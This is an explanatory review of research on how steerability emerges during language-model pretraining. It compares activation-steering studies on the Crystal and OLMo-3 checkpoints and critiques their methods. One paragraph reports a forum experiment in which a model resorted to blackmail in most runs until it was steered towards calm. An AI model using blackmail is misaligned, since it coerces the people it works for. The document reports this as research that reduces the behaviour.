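# How language models become controllable during pretraining, and what this shows about steering them

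## What it means to control a model, and how control is tracked through training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Controlling such a model means shifting what it writes in a chosen direction, such as towards anger, politeness or factual accuracy, without retraining it. Most people do this with written instructions, but researchers can also add a vector to the numbers the network computes as it writes. Both methods work on trained models but not on networks with random weights, so models must become controllable during training. The questions are when this happens and whether measurements made along the way can predict which behaviours will respond to control.

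Two studies differ widely on when in pretraining a model can first be steered through its internal activations. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to steer a model called Crystal towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of its training steps were complete. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-3, a model of similar size, could be steered towards three of four character traits after about 0.2% of its training. Comparing these results requires knowing what each team counted as control and how they tested for it.

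### Pretraining, base models and checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first phase of a model's training. The model predicts each next token in a large text corpus, and after every batch of text the training program adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to improve the predictions a little. Researchers date events in this phase by the number of these adjustments, called steps, or by the number of tokens processed. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 2,112 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, so each step covered about 4.3 million tokens.

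Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to reply to it. In an example from She and colleagues, a base model was given an insult ("You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!") and continued with a notice about a new track by a New Zealand band. A version with a little extra training on dialogues did reply to the user, though poorly, with thanks for the compliment.

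Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for the OLMo-3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI develops in the open. The models are first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question answering, and then trained briefly on long documents. Post-training follows, with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of demonstrations), preference tuning on better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so a base model of this kind has already been trained on many instructions before post-training begins.

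A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers routinely save checkpoints to recover from faults, and that outsiders can use the same files to study how a model developed. A researcher can run the same test on a series of checkpoints and plot the results over training time. The onset of an ability is the earliest tested checkpoint at which a given method detects it.

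### Prompts, steering vectors and conditioning signals

Prompt control changes a model's output by changing its input text, which can be an instruction, a description or a few examples. Base models often don't follow instructions, so the prompt has to make the wanted behaviour a natural continuation of the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do this by describing a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then having the model complete a sentence that starts with words such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

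Steering vectors change the network's internal state, not the prompt. The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (32 in Crystal). For each token, the network passes a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. The values of this vector on a given text are the model's activations. A steering vector is a direction in the same space. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a scaled copy of the steering vector to the activations at one or more layers, and the later layers compute with the altered values.

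Developers can also build control into pretraining with a conditioning signal, which is information about the coming text, such as a tag for its source or quality. The model receives this signal during training, and a user can set it later. Developers have to plan the signal before training starts, whereas prompts and steering vectors use what the model has already learned from ordinary training.

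### Reading a concept, expressing it, steering it, and following instructions

Talk of a model "having" a concept such as anger can refer to four different abilities, and each needs a test of its own.

A concept is readable if an observer can recover it from the model's activations. The usual criterion is linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates, for example, activations for angry text from those for calm text. A good boundary does not show that the model's later layers use the same difference to determine the next word. It might also work because of something that merely accompanies anger, such as exclamation marks.

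Prompted expression is how often a trait appears in a model's output when the prompt calls for it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call this the pass rate, and they count a continuation as a pass if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for the trait.

Steerability is how far a stated intervention shifts the output towards the target, compared with the same model without the intervention. The test prompts should be neutral, because their wording could otherwise produce the trait without the intervention. Either prompted expression or steerability can be strong while the other is weak. She et al. found that Crystal could write angrily on request before a vector could steer it to anger. Moskvoretskii et al. found that vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

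Instruction following is a more general ability to carry out many kinds of requests. A base model can express a trait on cue without this ability. For example, it can continue a paragraph about a malicious man with a malicious act because that is a likely continuation, without treating any of the text as an instruction.

### Making a steering vector by difference of means

Moskvoretskii and colleagues make their vectors by difference of means, a recipe they adapted from earlier work on post-trained models. They write contrasting prompts, some that elicit the trait and some that suppress it, and let the checkpoint generate continuations from each. Another language model, the judge, scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence, and only those above 50 on both scores stay in. For each remaining continuation they record the activations at one layer, averaged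 over the generated tokens. They then average within each group and subtract:

v = (mean activation, trait elicited) − (mean activation, trait suppressed)

Subtracting one average from the other largely cancels the features the two groups share, such as being English sentences about a man called Alex. Systematic differences between the groups remain. Ideally these reflect only the trait, but they can include vocabulary or tone introduced by the prompts. The filtering matters most at early checkpoints, where a prompt about a cruel man may produce gibberish or something bland. With enough such outputs in the data, the two averages would hardly differ in any meaningful way, and v would be mostly noise.

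Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers instead of the 4,096 in Crystal. Three continuations that express the trait have activations (4, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three that suppress it have activations (1, 5), (2, 7) and (3, 6), with mean (2, 6). The steering vector is (5, 2) − (2, 6) = (3, −4). Adding it to an activation raises the first number and lowers the second. Dividing the vector by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, −0.8), which has the same direction and length 1.

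She and her colleagues used a variant of this method. They fed the model pairs of short contrasting texts, took the activation at the last token of each text, and subtracted one activation from the other within each pair. They then kept the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. They noted that plain mean differences can give a similar picture of how well a concept aligns with the activations across layers and checkpoints, but left open whether the two kinds of vector steer equally well.

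### How much of the vector to add

A direction alone does not fix an intervention, because somebody must also decide how hard to push. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use this rule at the chosen layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

The hidden state h is the residual-stream vector that the rule updates while the model writes. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction, so the original length of v doesn't affect the strength of steering. The factor μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model under test, taken at the last token of each extraction prompt. The researcher sets the steering coefficient c. A value of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation, and a negative value would steer the model away from the trait.

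In the two-dimensional example, let μ be 6 and c be 0.5. The rule adds 0.5 × 6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.8, −2.4). A hidden state at (2, 6), the average for the suppressed trait, moves to (3.8, 3.6), which is three fifths of the way to the average for the expressed trait.

Including μ makes the push grow in proportion to the activations. Suppose training later doubles the size of all activations, so that the two averages lie 10 units apart instead of 5. A push of fixed length 3 would cover only three tenths of the gap, and the later checkpoint would look harder to steer although only the scale of its activations had changed. With the rule above, μ doubles to 12, the push grows to 6, and it still covers three fifths of the gap. Moskvoretskii et al. did measure large changes in activation length in OLMo-3, especially among early checkpoints. She et al. multiplied their vectors by a coefficient without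 this rescaling, and needed about 10 for the strongest effects in Crystal but about 3 in a second model, Amber. They mention internal scaling as a possible cause of the difference but did not investigate it.

After rescaling, c still has to be chosen. A weak push may have no effect and a strong one may make the text incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked values that preserved coherence (0.5 for three of the traits in OLMo-3, 0.3 for humour) and kept each fixed across that model's pretraining checkpoints.

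### From one test to a curve over training

Tracking control through pretraining means repeating the same small experiment on many copies of one model. In the OLMo-3 study it went as follows.

1. Choose the checkpoints. The team took 17, most of them early, where they expected the fastest change.
2. At each checkpoint, extract a vector from that checkpoint's own continuations, using 20 situations combined with 5 phrasings of the character description.
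3. Add the vector while the same checkpoint continues 20 neutral prompts that played no part in the extraction, 10 times each.
4. Have the judge model, here GPT-4.1-mini, score each continuation for the trait, and score coherence separately.
5. Subtract the average trait score that the same checkpoint gets on the same prompts without steering.

If a checkpoint's continuations average 2 points for malice without the vector and 18 with it, the steering effect is 16. Subtracting the unsteered score is essential because the model changes during training, and a rising raw score might only mean that it writes more dark stories even without the vector. The researcher can also add the vector from one checkpoint to another, a test known as transfer, to see whether a direction found early still works later.

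Any large disturbance of the activations could make the text strange, and the judge might score strange text as malicious. To check for this, the team ran two control experiments at the same strength, one with random directions and one with vectors computed after shuffling the labels "elicited" and "suppressed". Neither should raise the trait score. They also checked the judge against two people, who agreed with it in about 91% of comparisons. Each comparison paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70, so the result is little evidence that the judge can detect fine differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

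An onset found in this way depends on both the method and the model. If a checkpoint cannot write coherently, extraction from generated text yields no vector to test. A missing point on the curve therefore does not show that the effect was zero, since the direction may have formed before the method could find it. The measured onset also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. She and colleagues tested Crystal every 15,000 steps, or about 65 billion tokens, whereas OLMo-3 had processed only 12.6 billion tokens at the onset that Moskvoretskii and colleagues report.

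### Models with public checkpoints

All of this work depends on developers who publish intermediate weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released the suite that later releases followed. It has models of eight sizes, each trained once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates, with the data in the same order for every size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a later extension of the suite that includes models as small as 14 million parameters. The LLM360 project of Liu and colleagues released Amber, an English model, and Crystal, which was trained on both English and program code.

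The OLMo line has grown over three generations. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) provides checkpoints for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. In Switzerland, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues also provided checkpoints in *Apertus* (2025) for two multilingual models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. The table lists the models most important to the evidence on control.

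| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion | 154 per model | Biderman and colleagues |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 | Liu and colleagues |
| Crystal | 6.7 billion | about 1.4 trillion | 136, 143 or 152 | Tao and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo-3 | 7 and 32 billion | about 6 trillion | about one per 4 billion tokens (7B) | Ettinger and colleagues; Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
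| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | about one per 210 billion tokens (8B) | Hernández-Cano and colleagues; Moskvoretskii and colleagues |

Crystal's developers report three different checkpoint counts. Liu and colleagues give 143, while Tao and colleagues give 136 in their abstract and 152 in their introduction.

Pythia has the most detailed record of early training. Its developers saved the model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The first public checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the run, so experiments on the public checkpoints could not detect an onset at 0.2%. The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of text. The 12.6 billion tokens that make up 0.2% of OLMo-3's training would be about 4% of a Pythia run.

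Both onset dates come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. She and colleagues used Crystal and Amber, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the smaller OLMo-3 and Apertus models. Checkpoints also exist for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but neither steering study used them.

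## Steering emotions and test answers in the Crystal model

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, steered checkpoints of Crystal towards six emotions and towards correct answers on four multiple-choice tests. They wanted to find out when each kind of steering starts to work, and whether they could detect this from measurements of the activations alone. The paper, published in the Findings of the EMNLP 2025 conference, has the same method, tables, steering coefficients and stated limitations as its earlier version, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*

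### Which part of Crystal's training the study covers

Crystal's developers trained it in three phases. Tao and colleagues report that phase 1 took 79,721 steps and 345 billion tokens, about 95% of them natural language. Phase 2 took 214,387 steps and 927 billion tokens, 63% of them code. A short third phase added about 100 billion tokens, mostly Python and web code. The file names on the model's download page, IFM's *CrystalCoder*, show that the developers number the checkpoints separately within each phase.

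She and her colleagues give training progress in percentages, which probably count phase 2 alone. One of their tables lists checkpoints at 7.00%, 13.99% and 20.99% of training, which match 15,000, 30,000 and 45,000 of the 214,387 steps in phase 2. Their final checkpoint also seems to be the end of phase 2, because they describe CrystalChat, the developers' own chat model, as a fine-tuned version of it, and according to LLM360's *CrystalChat*, the developers built that model from the last checkpoint of phase 2.

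On this reading, Crystal had already processed 345 billion tokens at "0%". The earliest checkpoint in the table had seen about 410 billion tokens, nearly a third of the text in phases 1 and 2 together. The 68% mark for anger corresponds to about 975 billion tokens, or 77% of that text. The study therefore cannot show whether steering worked during phase 1, when Crystal was learning almost entirely from natural language. Steering could have worked at the end of phase 1 and then stopped when the developers switched to mostly code. Tao and colleagues did see benchmark performance drop slightly at the switch and then recover.

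### Dialogue training before every test

Before steering Crystal's checkpoints, She and colleagues fine-tuned each one for a single pass over a tenth of a dialogue dataset, because the base models gave irrelevant replies to the test prompts. They wanted just enough training for the model to recognise a conversation and reply.

How much training this involved is unclear. A tenth of the 458 million tokens the paper lists would be about 46 million, but its table of settings gives 260 iterations of 4 sequences, each at most 512 tokens long, which is only about half a million tokens.

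To see how much fine-tuning changed the models, the team compared their accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, before and after. The gain was between 0 and 2.7 percentage points at all 15 checkpoints in the table. This suggests that fine-tuning added little knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning changed how the models reply to an insult.

The results therefore show when a checkpoint becomes steerable after some dialogue training, and the base model may become steerable at a different point. An early checkpoint could contain a usable direction for anger and still learn too little from the short fine-tuning to write a sensible reply. Dialogue data also contain many polite answers, so a steering vector for anger would have to overcome any politeness the checkpoint had just learned. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided these problems by having OLMo-3 continue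 sentences, which a base model can do without dialogue training, and they found that steering began to work much earlier.

### How the Intervention Detector works

She and her colleagues adapted their set of measurements, the Intervention Detector (ID), from existing methods for making steering vectors. For an emotion, it works as follows.

1. Prepare pairs of short texts. The team had ChatGPT write 1,500 scenarios and drew 256 pairs at random for each experiment. In a pair for happiness, one text names happiness, describes an unexpected compliment from a friend, and ends "The intensity of happiness is:". The other text follows the same pattern for a different emotion, such as anger at someone who jumps a queue.
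2. In every layer, subtract the paired last-token activations as described earlier, normalise the differences so that all 4,096 dimensions have a similar range, and take their first principal component as the concept vector v.
3. Compute the inner product of v with the last-token activation h of a text held back for testing. The result is the ID score, I = h · v.

An inner product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. With the vector (0.6, −0.8) from the earlier example, an activation of (5, 1) from a text that expresses the trait scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2. An activation of (2, 7) from a text that suppresses it scores 1.2 − 5.6 = −4.4. A high score means the activation lies far along the concept's direction.

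The score depends on the length of the activations as well as their direction. If training doubled both activations to (10, 2) and (4, 14), the scores would double to 4.4 and −8.8, but a flat boundary would separate the two texts no better than before. The published heatmaps have scores above 0.8 in some layers, so the team may have rescaled the scores, though the formula doesn't include rescaling.

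The two texts in a pair differ in both the scenario and the emotion word just before the end, so a vector made from them may encode the word "happiness" as well as the feeling that the scenario describes.

The first principal component can miss the concept, because standard software subtracts the average from the data before finding the direction of greatest variation. Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, −4), (4, −4) and (2, −4). Their average is (3, −4), which a difference of means would use as the steering vector. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first principal component points along (1, 0). The component misses the concept only when the pairs vary mostly in something else. If some scenarios are much angrier than others, anger itself may be the main source of variation. She and colleagues do not specify how they centred the differences. They also describe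 an alternative that subtracts one group's average from the other's, which would avoid the problem.

The team then derives three further measures from the scores and vectors.

Entropy shows how evenly the scores are spread over the layers. At each checkpoint, the team divides every layer's score by the sum over all layers, giving shares p, and computes

E = −Σ p log p

If all 32 layers of Crystal had equal scores, the entropy would be log 32, or about 3.47. If ten layers shared the whole score equally, it would be log 10, or about 2.30, and with twenty layers, about 3.00. She and colleagues found that entropy starts high, when the scores are low and spread across the layers, and falls as the upper layers begin to align with the concept. It then rises slightly as more layers align, and steering tends to start working around this stage. Weak scores in all layers can give the same entropy as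 strong scores in all layers. The team presents entropy as a sign of the general trend, which is too gradual to pinpoint an onset.

Subtracting the score of layer l − 1 from the score of layer l shows where in the network the alignment increases abruptly. A large positive difference means that layer l's activations fit the concept vector much better than those of the layer below.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two checkpoints' concept vectors at the same layer. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The team looked for sudden drops, which would indicate that training had reorganised the concept. But a principal component has no natural sign, because v and −v describe the same line of variation. Unless the software fixes the sign the same way at every checkpoint, an arbitrary flip would also look like a sudden drop.

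### When each emotion became steerable

To test steering, She and colleagues added the concept vectors to the upper layers while each fine-tuned checkpoint wrote a reply. ChatGPT then rated how intense the emotion in the reply was.

The effect of steering towards anger rose sharply after the 68% mark. The nearest checkpoints in the paper's accuracy table are at 63% and 70%, so if the steering tests used the same checkpoints, the change could have happened anywhere between those two. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust responded later and more weakly, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The paper gives no onset for happiness, the sixth emotion.

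The ID scores for anger followed a similar course. Before 48% of training they resembled noise in every layer. After 68% they exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers, and the high scores later spread further down the network. The team repeated this measurement with five random seeds. In layer 28, the concept vectors of emotions that became steerable early also dropped in cosine similarity early. The first principal component initially explained about as much of the variation as each of the next few, but it came to dominate as pretraining went on.

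She and colleagues conclude that linear separability correlates strongly with the emergence of steering, but they report no correlation coefficient. Some agreement is expected because both tests use the same vector. If the vector at an early checkpoint is mostly noise, held-out texts will score low on it and adding it to the activations will do little. The results support the idea that steering needs a well-defined direction, but they don't show whether the early model lacked one or the method failed to find it.

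### Anger on request and anger by steering

Prompting works earlier in pretraining than steering does, and she and her colleagues take this as evidence that expression and steerability are separate abilities. They argue that a model can represent a concept without making it linearly separable, and that steering by adding a vector requires linear separability.

This could happen if an early checkpoint represented anger differently in different contexts, for example along one direction for insults and another for complaints about bad service. A prompt about an insult would activate the first direction, and the model could continue angrily. But a single vector computed from many scenarios would match neither direction well.

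The same gap could also result from a poor estimate of the vector or from steering with the wrong strength. A transfer test would help separate these explanations. If the final checkpoint's vector could steer an earlier checkpoint that did not respond to its own vector, the earlier model must already have been able to respond, and the extraction method would be at fault. If the final checkpoint's vector also failed, the earlier model might not use any such direction, or might use one that later training moved. The team compared vectors from different checkpoints but did not report steering one checkpoint with another's vector. Their result shows that prompting for anger worked earlier than this steering method did, though a better vector might narrow the gap.

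### How strongly the team steered

The paper gives two steering strengths for Crystal. The method section reports a coefficient of 40 in the top 10 layers for all experiments, while the limitations section gives the value of about 10 mentioned earlier. She and colleagues do not reconcile the two values, but they could both be correct if they refer to different numbers of layers, because additions accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer.

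The appendix shows how much the number of layers matters. In each example, a steered CrystalChat appears to be answering the same insult.

| Emotion | Coefficient | Layers steered, from the top | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40 | 3 | puzzled, asks why the user no longer likes it |
| Anger | 40 | 5 | mildly reproachful |
| Anger | 40 | 7 | abusive |
| Sadness | 40 | 7 | puzzled, offers to talk |
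| Sadness | 40 | 11 | regretful and lonely |
| Happiness | 40 | 7 | puzzled, wants to put things right |
| Happiness | 40 | 11 | delighted with the user |
| Happiness | 60 | 15 | disconnected phrases about sharing and sunshine |

(The appendix lists the anger examples under "Anger" but labels the individual runs "sadness".)

At a coefficient of 40, steering seven layers produced clear anger but neither sadness nor happiness, and the next setting shown for those two is eleven layers. Steering ten layers, the setting used for all the emotions, may therefore have been easily strong enough for anger but barely strong enough for sadness, which could explain part of the difference in onset between the emotions. The examples can only suggest this because there is one reply per setting. A proper test would vary the strength separately for each emotion at each checkpoint.

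Pushing harder alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a strong push can make the reply incoherent, as it did with the happy reply. It can also produce a different kind of effect. The forum post *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction* reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to something qualitatively different from anger when researchers pushed the anger vector hard enough. A low anger rating at one fixed strength could therefore mean that the push was too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction.

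Using an insult as the test prompt is a further complication, because anger is a natural response to it. Even a modest push might make the model reply angrily, while disgust or surprise would need a larger change from what it was likely to write anyway.

### How ChatGPT scored the replies

ChatGPT rated each reply against an example with a fixed score of 10. The example was always CrystalChat's own steered output for the same emotion. For anger, it was a paragraph scolding the user for not reading the instructions. The fixed example was meant to reduce bias in the ratings.

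For each emotion, ChatGPT sees the same reference example of a 10 at every checkpoint, which makes that emotion's scores easier to compare across checkpoints. But each emotion has its own reference, and the paper does not show that CrystalChat's steered sadness was as intense as its steered anger. If the sad reference was only faintly sad, faintly sad text from a checkpoint could get a high score. The sharp rise for anger is therefore more credible than the ranking of the emotions.

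The choice also favours later checkpoints to some extent. CrystalChat comes from the final checkpoint and has much more dialogue training than the test models. A reply might score well partly because it resembles CrystalChat's style, and later checkpoints are more likely to write in that style. The team reports no comparison of ChatGPT's ratings with human ratings.

She and her colleagues also report no random-direction control like the one in the OLMo-3 study. They repeated some experiments with several random seeds, but this only tests whether a result is stable. The omission is less serious for anger in the final model. In reply to the same insult, the anger vector produced abuse and the happiness vector produced delight, and a general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to do both. The control would be more important for weak effects, such as those for surprise and disgust.

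*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a forum post, describes a separate experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail in 67% of runs without steering. Weak steering towards calm lowered the rate to 13%. At twice that strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most outputs coherent, while random directions of the same strength broke the model completely. This comparison let the author attribute the coherent results to the direction rather than the strength of the steering.

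### Steering towards correct answers

Emotion ratings depend on a judge's opinion, but multiple-choice tests have known answers. The experiments used four such tests: RACE, which asks about a text passage; OpenBookQA (OBQA), which tests factual knowledge; and the easy and challenging sets of ARC.

For these tests, one text in each pair combines a question with a correct answer and ends by asking for the probability that the statement is true. The other combines the same question with an incorrect answer and ends by asking for the probability that the statement is false. As with the emotions, the final words differ along with the content, so the vector may partly encode the difference between the words "true" and "false". The paper warns that the vector may not correspond to truthfulness or correctness, and describes it as the model's attempt to answer correctly.

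The team then compared accuracy with and without the vector, using five random seeds and counting the model's highest-scored option as its answer. The vector reduced accuracy at early checkpoints and increased it at late ones. She and colleagues attribute the early losses to noisy vectors. A random-direction control would have been useful here too, since any strong push might damage an early model's ability to answer. The late gains are harder to explain this way, but a push could also raise accuracy by correcting a bias, such as choosing the first option too often, without making the model's knowledge more accessible.

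The team also asked whether the biggest jump in ID score between neighbouring layers indicates when steering begins to help.

| Test | Checkpoint with the biggest jump | Steering first improves accuracy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 93% | 90% | jump 3 points later |
| OBQA | 63% | 65% | jump 2 points earlier |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% | same time |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 98% | jump 2 points later |

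As She and colleagues point out, the biggest jump and the point when steering starts to work are close together in all four tests. But the jump could have served as an early warning only on OBQA, where it came first. On RACE and ARC-Easy it came after steering already worked, and on ARC-Challenge it would have given no advance notice.

Even that order is uncertain. The team states that it used checkpoints 15,000 steps apart, or about 7 percentage points of training, but the gaps in the table are 3 points or less. The paper does not explain where values such as 93% and 98% come from. According to the text, the two ARC sets first benefit only at the final checkpoint, but the table gives 98% and 99%.

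A developer also can't know during a training run whether a jump is the biggest, because a later checkpoint may have a bigger one. If jumps tend to grow throughout training, the biggest will come near the end, and so will the first benefit of steering for a skill that the model learns late. The two could therefore coincide without being closely connected, and four tests are too few to rule this out. The paper's introduction presents the Detector as a way to predict when and how far a concept becomes steerable, but its method section more cautiously describes the measures as heuristic cues.

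The late timing may be related to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the weights is. According to Tao and colleagues, the rate fell from about 0.0088 to 0.00014 in phase 2 of Crystal's training, and a model's representations may settle as the adjustments shrink. This kind of effect was considered by She and colleagues, who repeated their fine-tuning with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. They attribute the steady rise in ID scores to pretraining, with a further gain from fine-tuning. However, they changed only the fine-tuning learning rate. Testing the effect of the falling rate in pretraining would require training Crystal again with a different schedule.

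### What the team repeated on Amber

She and colleagues also applied the Detector to Amber at every tenth of its pretraining. The heatmaps of ID scores for the six emotions looked similar to those for Crystal, with alignment developing during training. The published results for Amber include only these scores, with no steered replies or ratings of emotional intensity, so they don't show when anger or any other emotion became steerable in it.

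The team did steer Amber, since the limitations mention the coefficient that worked best for it. But the paper doesn't show the outputs, so readers cannot check whether Amber's scores rose when steering began to work, a relationship the Detector depends on. Readers also cannot check this for refusal in Crystal. In a smaller test, the team computed refusal scores using pairs from an earlier steering study, and the heatmap resembled those for the emotions, but the paper reports no attempt to make the checkpoints refuse.

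## Steering character traits in OLMo-3 and Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered base models, which had not received the dialogue training given to the Crystal checkpoints. They could steer three of the four character traits almost as soon as the model could write coherent sentences. They also added vectors from pretraining checkpoints to the finished chat models to test whether directions learned in pretraining survive post-training.

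### Persona vectors in chat models and base models

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method for chat models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the researcher only has to describe the trait in ordinary language, and the rest is automatic. The model answers under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), one to show the trait and one to show the opposite. The vector is the difference of means between the two sets of answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that system prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning data can all shift a chat model along these same vectors.

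Moskvoretskii and colleagues used four traits. Two came from Chen and colleagues: evil, which means seeking to harm or manipulate people, and sycophantic, which means telling people what they want to hear. The other two were impolite and humorous. Base models aren't trained to obey system prompts, so for these models the team used the third-person descriptions of Alex instead. In one pair for evil, Alex either enjoys the suffering he causes or follows "a strong ethical compass".

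This adaptation also changes what the vector represents. In a chat model, it separates the assistant's own malicious answers from its kind ones, while in a base model it separates text about a malicious man from text about a kind one. Both contrasts may involve the same direction, but only a test on a chat model can show this.

The 17 OLMo-3 checkpoints ran from 4.2 billion tokens to the finished base model at 6.08 trillion, with nine of them below 100 billion. Continuations were limited to 64 tokens. The test prompts were meant to be neutral, and many were, such as one about advising someone on a quick career, but another was about what Alex would do to get revenge on someone who had hurt him deeply. Subtracting the unsteered score accounts for such prompts, and that score was low anyway, at 1.5 out of 100 for evil in the finished base model.

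### The onset in OLMo-3

At 4.2 billion tokens, the continuations were too incoherent to yield a vector for any trait. At 8.4 billion, the continuations meant to be evil or humorous passed the coherence filter but did not show the trait, and the sycophantic and impolite ones were still incoherent. The next checkpoint, at 12.6 billion, gave working vectors for evil, sycophantic and impolite. The table shows how far steering raised the judge's score at selected checkpoints.

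| Tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion | no vector | no vector | no vector | no vector |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | no vector |
| 21.0 billion | +8.7* | +8.8* | +13.6 | +1.2* |
| 41.9 billion | +11.5 | +20.9 | +22.5 | −1.0* |
| 83.9 billion | +18.6 | +7.6* | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 1.25 trillion | +16.6 | +22.1 | +31.5 | +2.1* |
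| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

(An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Results are from Moskvoretskii and colleagues.)

The effect for evil more than doubled from +9.69 at 12.6 billion tokens to +20.37 at 29.4 billion, then stopped rising and was +16.47 at the end. The paper nevertheless describes it as saturated by about 12 billion tokens.

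These are averages on a 100-point scale, and individual continuations varied widely. In a separate test of the finished base model, steering raised the evil score by an average of 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5, so most continuations probably changed little while a minority became much more evil. One example, from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, uses a prompt about how Alex would deal with business competitors. He produces things that nobody else could in the unsteered continuation, but goes about "killing and maiming" in the steered one, which the judge scored 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

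The examples make steering at this checkpoint look more reliable than it was. The paper introduces them by describing the evil, sycophantic and impolite traits as comparatively easy to steer at this checkpoint, but the average effects for evil and sycophantic were not significant (p = 0.086 and 0.186).

Sycophancy was the least consistent of the three early traits. Its effect was not significant at four of the 15 checkpoints that yielded a vector, and it fell from +36.2 to +16.2 over the last 50 billion tokens. Some of this variation may be noise, because each average is over only 20 prompts. Even for evil, the finished base model gained 16.5 points in one experiment and 11.2 in another that used the same kind of prompt, so differences of about five points between checkpoints are weak evidence of a real change.

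The p-values are also not corrected for multiple testing. There are 58 tests across the four traits and their checkpoints, so about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance if steering had no effect. Of the 58, 47 were significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives and which the team used for some other tables, would remove only one of them. The three results at 12.6 billion tokens would remain significant.

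As controls, the team tested random directions and vectors computed from shuffled labels at five checkpoints, with three random seeds each. Both kinds had effects near zero, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. For sycophancy, most of the controls lowered the score, so a general disturbance of the network does not explain why the real vectors raised it.

### Why the true onset could be earlier

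Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their date for the three directions conservative because extraction depends on coherent text that shows the trait. The directions had appeared by then and may have appeared earlier.

The published transfer tests only add vectors to later models, namely the finished base model and the post-trained models. A reverse test could add the vector from 12.6 billion tokens to the checkpoint at 8.4 billion, whose continuations for evil were coherent but not malicious enough to pass the filter. If the continuations became malicious, the earlier model would already have been able to use the direction.

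The filter also helps explain why checkpoints with low pass rates gave vectors as strong as those from later checkpoints. It keeps only successful continuations, so a checkpoint that seldom writes a malicious continuation can still yield a good vector if the few it writes are clear examples.

### The weak and late effect for humour

Humour first yielded a vector at 21 billion tokens, but the steering effect was small and often indistinguishable from zero. The effect was significant at every tested checkpoint only from 2.97 trillion tokens onwards, about halfway through training, and it never exceeded 9 points in the base model. In an early attempt, the steered model attributed the history of the internet to a well-known troll named "Squid", and the judge scored this 38.5 for humour.

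Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that each trait's onset depends on how common and simple it is. Malice is widespread online and easy to express, whereas a joke depends on context, which the model is still learning to use. This is plausible, but they did not count how often each trait appears in the training data. They also steered humour less strongly than the other traits, with a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and at layer 20 instead of layer 16. The lower strength can't be the whole explanation, because the same setting raised humour by 23.3 points in the model after supervised fine-tuning.

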